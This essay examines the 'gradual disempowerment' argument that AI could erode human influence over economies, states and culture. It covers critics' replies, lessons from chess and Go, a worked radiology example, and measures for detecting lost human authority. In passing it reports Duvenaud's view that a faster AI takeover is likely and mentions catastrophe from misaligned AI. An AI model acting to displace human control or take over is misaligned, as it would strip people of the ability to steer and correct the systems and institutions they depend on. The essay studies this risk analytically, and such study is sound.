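Kulveit and colleagues argue that when the economy stops serving people, state intervention can just move the problem into politics. If AI takes most jobs and the government supports everyone with taxes on AI companies, people still have an income. But they now depend on the government for money while it no longer depends on their taxes, which weakens their political position.

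In the milder outcome the paper describes, people might live comfortably but have little say in anything. In the more severe one, they might eventually be unable to afford land, energy and food that AI-run businesses can use more profitably. Either could happen if each firm and government just followed its own incentives, even if no AI wanted power.

Duvenaud personally estimates a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. His estimate covers more than gradual disempowerment. He thinks the most likely scenario is that gradual disempowerment makes some progress before a faster AI takeover happens.

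### Critics and replies

Many critics accept that most people could lose influence but doubt that everyone would. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, people would lose their wages but still own the companies. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to the owners, and if AIs do earn something, governments can tax it heavily. The likely result is an extreme concentration of power among a few people. The critique's rough guess is that a future in which developers solve alignment (getting AI systems to reliably do what the people in charge of them intend) but all humans still lose power is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

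A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment*, the online post introducing the paper, asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power and why no politician would win an election by promising to stop the process. The commenter wanted a simple story in which every step was plausible.

Duvenaud answered Wiblin with two historical examples. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet other people captured most of the new wealth. Kings once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. He thinks people who own a vast machine economy, but don't understand it or contribute to it, would be similarly vulnerable. He admitted that he has no conclusive account of how they would lose even a small permanent share. In both examples power passed to other people, which is closer to what the critics expect than to what he fears.

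Most people lose their agency whether power is concentrated in a small group of owners or firms gradually hand their decisions to AI. The remedies differ, however, because breaking up companies and taxing fortunes would help against a concentration of power but wouldn't stop thousands of smaller firms from relying on AI to make their decisions.

People could also use AI to protect their influence. Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the paper favourably in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, and one reader objected in the comments that a properly built AI would act as an extension of its user and so make the user more powerful. One of the paper's co-authors replied that loyal assistants might still fail where everyone has to cooperate. If several small states in an arms race each had an AI diplomat, the diplomats might agree on a treaty, or they might race to make threats they couldn't take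 back. The co-author was uncertain and said the outcome depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together.

The critics also ask how strong the competition will be. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, few countries and companies lead in AI, so their leaders could agree on limits. A simple model shows how much depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose firms that let AI decide grow at a yearly rate d, firms that keep people in charge grow at a rate h, and no firm switches. The size of the delegating firms relative to the others after t years is

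ratio after t years = starting ratio × ((1 + d) / (1 + h))ᵗ

If the delegating firms start with 1% of the market and grow by 10% a year while the others grow by 5%, they would need about 99 years to reach half the market, which would give governments time to pass many laws. If the delegating firms grow by 30% a year instead, they would need about 22 years.

Real firms do switch, though, and they can copy a rival much faster than the rival can ruin them. Professional Go players' openings began to improve within months of the first public engine's release, long before refusing to use an engine could have forced anyone out of the profession.

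If disempowerment is gradual, people may be able to deal with it as it appears. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* recommends leaving most of the work until later, when people will understand the problem better and have stronger AI to help. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit replies that critics tend to shift the problem from one institution to another. They trust the state to control the economy, culture to control the state, and economic power to shape culture, although all three are coming to rely less on people. This is a good reply to someone who simply trusts another institution to cope, but it doesn't show that all three will weaken at the same speed. If one weakens much more slowly, people could use it to protect the others.

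Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual disempowerment argument leaves out resistance. He finds feedback in it that makes things worse, but none that slows the decline. He expects conflict between people who depend on AI for their living and people who lose out because of it. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have different institutions. Skilled professionals may be better able to organise than earlier displaced workers were, and he points to the Hollywood writers who went on strike and demanded rules on AI.

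Jedlička's point about different countries seems right, and it makes a single worldwide outcome less likely. Resistance is harder to assess. His examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and he concedes that such revolts often had little lasting effect. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to make protest less effective. Duvenaud adds that a government would have more reason to restrict people if millions of them were unemployed and had time to protest.

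*How to Count AIs* (2026), which deals with legal liability for AI agents, relies on politics as a safeguard, since people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. Duvenaud doubts this will be enough. He expects politicians to promise to protect jobs and then find that competition leaves them no workable way to do it.

Some of the disagreement is about whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to let a well-aligned AI decide could be a grave mistake. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, also treats deference as harmless in itself. Chess players have shown that people can defer to machines' judgement and still choose their own goals.

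### Two lessons from the same games

In *Our Deep Blue Moment*, published in Persuasion 26 years after Kasparov's defeat, the journalist Francisco Toro drew a hopeful lesson. Despite fears that machines would displace human mastery of chess, players studied with the machines and became better than ever. Toro expects the lawyers and doctors of 2050 to be much better than today's for the same reason. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, adds that more people play chess than ever, with large increases among the young, especially young women. On this view, people kept playing, improved and kept control of the rules after machines surpassed them, and other professions can do the same.

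The evidence on skill supports part of this, at least for openings in Go. The weak step in the argument is the comparison between grandmasters and lawyers. A grandmaster has to learn from the engine because the rules forbid consulting it during the game. Nobody has the same reason to stop lawyers from using AI while they work, and a client who can get a good contract directly from AI may not pay for a lawyer who has studied with it. A reader of Toro's essay reported a doctor's forecast that "the doctor will specialize in taking responsibility," which would be a real but much smaller role.

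Another example in Toro's essay counts against Toro's argument. Kasparov trained the teenage Carlsen, but computers soon made Kasparov unnecessary as a trainer. Audiences wanted to see Carlsen himself play, but he could get the good advice he wanted from a machine.

A more worrying lesson is that people quickly handed authority over judgement to engines, although no law or employer required it. Chess commentators tried to work without an engine in 2013 and gave up within a year. In a comment in *Gwern about centaurs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern estimates that teams of a person and a machine stayed useful for barely a decade in chess and at most a year in Go. *Chess as a prediction model of the artificial intelligence* applies this to programming. On this view, nothing protects the human role outside games, because even if an AI explains its work well, people need time to understand the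 explanation, and a business under pressure won't pay for that time.

Gwern's figure for chess is at the low end. If the useful period ran from Kasparov's 1998 experiment to the arrival of self-taught engines, it lasted nearly twenty years. Professionals who refused engines could not have kept up, so it is also misleading to say that nobody had to defer to them. But licensing laws, juries and elections all protect human roles outside games, so it is too strong to say that nothing does. How long these protections will last depends partly on how closely each field resembles chess.

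### Four conditions that held in chess and Go

Players kept their place under unusually favourable conditions:

- The human performance was itself the product. Audiences wanted to watch people play.
- People owned the rules. Federations and organisers could ban engines during games and enforce the ban reasonably well.
- The tools were cheap and open. Anyone could run, test and copy a superhuman engine.
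- Errors harmed no third party. A bad move cost only the person who played it.

Chess and Go can't show how institutions treat people they no longer need, because tournament organisers never stopped needing players. The games therefore don't test the argument's first premise. They do support the premise that AI reduces the need for people, but only where a person's work was just a means to something else. Players came to need trainers, analysts and senior masters less, for the same reason that Carlsen stopped needing Kasparov.

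In these games, competition pushed professionals to rely on engines at home, where the rules allowed them, but not during games, where the rules banned them. A rule can therefore limit the competitive pressure to rely on machines if it binds every competitor and officials can catch most of those who break it. Chess could also keep its rule because nobody outside the game needed the best moves.

The chess and Go cases cannot show whether losses of human influence in different parts of society reinforce one another, because people still ran the economy, the government and the courts throughout these years. Chess.com's dispute with FIDE was a small example of money turning into influence, but people held the power on both sides, as critics of the gradual disempowerment argument would expect.

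### Medicine, law, research and government

Anicker warns against assuming that other fields will follow chess. He suggests that what happens in them may depend partly on whether people value a practice because of the person doing it. Spectators care about a chess game partly because they can see that the players care. He thinks art, sport, religion, friendship and love may be protected in the same way, while humans will find it much harder to keep a central place in fields that people value for their results.

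The other feature is whether everyone can see who is better, as they can in chess. Journalism has no clear test of skill, so journalists can emphasise AI's weaknesses for longer and redefine good work around what people contribute. Anicker expects this to slow the transfer of authority, and thinks the transfer may never happen in fields with very weak standards of performance, such as poetry.

His two features barely cover who controls the tools or who suffers from mistakes. The table shows how all four conditions apply to other fields. The entries are rough judgements, since each field includes many kinds of work.

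| Field | Human performance is the product | People own the rules | Tools are cheap and open | Errors harm no third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Medicine | For some of the care | Yes, under cost pressure | Depends on the supplier | No |
| Law | For some hearings | Yes | Depends on the supplier | No |
| Research | Seldom | In part | In part | Sometimes |
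| Government | For elections and representation | Yes, but rivals abroad don't share them | Seldom in defence | No |

Anicker's medical example is radiology, where doctors diagnose disease from scans. Patients want an accurate diagnosis and have little reason to care whether they can identify with whoever made it. They may still want a person to explain it and sit with them afterwards. Medical regulators can require a doctor's involvement, but unlike a chess federation, they have to consider whether the requirement causes deaths.

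Anicker names both law and medicine as fields where AI may redistribute authority, but he works out the comparison only for medicine. His criterion of visible skill suggests that judges could keep their authority longer than radiologists, because no later test can show whether a five-year sentence was right in the way a biopsy can show whether a scan revealed cancer. Defendants may also want a person to hear their case, and may accept the verdict more readily if one does. This preference probably protects lawyers who draft leases less, since their clients mostly want a lease that works.

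Lawmakers and judges control the law directly, but they could lose that control. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people now write, interpret and enforce the law, and use their discretion at every stage. If AI drafted and interpreted legislation, the law could become so complex that nobody could use it without AI. People already depend on lawyers to deal with courts, and this would extend that dependence. But a client can at least change lawyers, or ask another one whether the first was right.

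Research results can mostly be used apart from the people who produce them, as the mathematics of 2026 showed. Universities can decide what earns a doctorate, but they can't stop a company from publishing theorems. The tools are only partly open, since companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves. Research errors can also harm people in some fields, such as drug trials, though an error in pure mathematics may harm nobody.

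In government, whether a human is part of the product depends on the kind of work. People want representatives who answer to them, so a human is part of the product in a parliament, but hardly anyone wants a person to calculate their tax refund. Citizens also control the rules only within their own country, and a government that limits its use of AI can't make a rival country do the same.

The pressure to rely on machines is clearest in the military case. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that declining to use a superior system can look irresponsible to those in charge of national security. It also describes how a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles in September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report a false alarm, but an automatic response would have given him no chance to act on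 his doubt.

The paper suggests that each country should insist on human control of its *adversaries'* weapons. Similarly, chess players accept the ban on engines because each wants the opponent to play without one. Human control of weapons is harder to enforce, because an arbiter can search a player for a phone, but an inspector can't easily tell whether the officer beside a weapons system is really free to refuse.

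### A hospital department with a better diagnostic system

A hypothetical radiology department reads 100,000 scans a year, of which 1,000 show cancer. Its ten doctors find 800 of the cancers, and a new diagnostic system finds 900. The doctors and the system raise the same number of false alarms.

At first the hospital gives the doctors the final word. They catch 20 of the 100 cancers that the system missed, but wrongly dismiss 50 of those it found:

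900 + 20 − 50 = 870

The department now finds 70 more cancers than it did without the system, and 30 fewer than the system would find alone. If the hospital kept a record of both answers, the difference would exceed two standard errors after about 300 cancers, or less than four months of scans. In practice it would take longer, because a cancer that everyone missed may not be found for years.

The chess players' best protection is that people value the human performance itself. The doctors lack this protection because their readings are only a means to a diagnosis. Patients who want to talk to a doctor want to do so after the reading, and the hospital might need three doctors for that rather than ten.

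Suppose the regulator requires a doctor to sign every report, and the hospital keeps only one doctor to save money. Working 220 eight-hour days a year, that doctor has about a minute per scan, which is hardly enough time to disagree with the system. The doctor still has the legal authority to do so but can't use it in practice. A better rule would let doctors add to the system's findings but not dismiss any. On the same figures, the department would find 920 cancers, more than the system alone, though with more false alarms. But the hospital would have to keep enough doctors to read the scans properly, and each improvement in the system would make their cost harder to justify.

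If a medical AI system is open, doctors can run it on old cases, change one detail at a time and learn where it fails, as Go players do with KataGo, and hospitals can share their findings. If a single company runs the system and forbids such tests, doctors see only its answers and will learn less from it. The company can also change the system without asking them.

Of these conditions, the consequences of errors separate the hospital from chess most sharply. A chess player who ignores the engine may lose, which is part of the game. When doctors overrule the system and are wrong more often than right, 30 people a year go without a diagnosis they could have had. Decent managers would feel obliged to take the final decision away from the doctors, even without pressure from competitors.

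The same concern for patients is a reason to keep skilled doctors. A blind spot like the one opponents found in KataGo could affect every hospital using the system at once, and somebody has to be able to notice it. Doctors' unaided performance may also decline, as it seemed to in the Polish colonoscopy study, so the hospital would have to pay for regular practice without the system.

So far the doctors have lost authority over judgement. Authority over ends depends on who decides how suspicious a scan must look before the system raises an alarm. Suppose a more sensitive setting would find 10 more cancers a year but call back 2,000 more healthy people for frightening, unnecessary appointments, or 200 for each extra cancer found. Greater accuracy cannot settle whether that is worth it. If patients, doctors and the public choose the setting and the system follows it, they still control what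 the department is for. They lose that control too if the setting is simply the supplier's default, or is chosen for the hospital's income from extra appointments, and nobody who objects can change it.

One such hospital does not disempower humanity, and its patients are probably better off. But each step in the example was reasonable given the managers' position, and Kulveit and colleagues expect gradual disempowerment to happen through steps like these.

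### How to tell which authority has gone

Figures on how many people use AI can't distinguish the two losses. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of programmers who have AI write all their code. They may have lost something important, or may just be getting more of what they want. The paper recommends adding other evidence to the usage figures, such as interviews with people who use AI in a given job.

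Kulveit and colleagues propose many measures, including AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, the complexity of new laws, and how much democratic procedures still influence outcomes. The share of company decisions mainly measures how much authority AI has over judgement. It could reach 100% while shareholders, staff and customers still got what they asked for. Of these four measures, only the influence of democratic procedures directly measures whether people's aims have any effect.

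A more direct test is to watch what happens when people try to use their authority.

| What people do | If they have lost only judgement | If they are losing ends as well |
|---|---|---|
| Change the goal | Results change to match | Results stay much the same |
| Challenge a decision | Someone outside the system can reverse it | The system reviews its own decision |
| Try to change supplier or stop using the system | They can, at a price | They can't, or a rival would ruin them |
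| Ask who chose the current aims | They can name people and replace them | Nobody knows, or nobody can replace them |

By these signs, professional chess has lost only judgement. When organisers adopted random starting positions and faster games, players and engines had to adapt. The hospital could check this in the same way, by changing its alarm setting and seeing whether the number of patients it calls back changes as expected.

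A single failure is weak evidence of disempowerment, since governments often missed their targets long before AI. The evidence would be stronger if the same kind of decision had less and less effect over several years, especially where AI had taken over most of the work. A right that nobody has used for a decade is also weak evidence, because people may be content or may have given up trying. Regular trials, such as a day each month without the system or an occasional change of supplier, would help show which.

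The hardest loss to detect is one in which people's aims change to fit the system. *Who's in Charge?* raises the possibility that teams of people and AI will outcompete people working alone, even though what the teams produce expresses human values less well. If team members also came to prefer what the AI tends to produce, they would report getting exactly what they wanted. The hospital could look for this by asking doctors and patients, before they see the current setting, how many false alarms they would accept, and by asking new groups every few years. If the answers drifted towards the supplier's default, the system might be shaping people's aims, or its results might have given them good reasons to change their minds. To tell which, interviewers would have to ask for those reasons and compare the answers with those from hospitals that use a different default.
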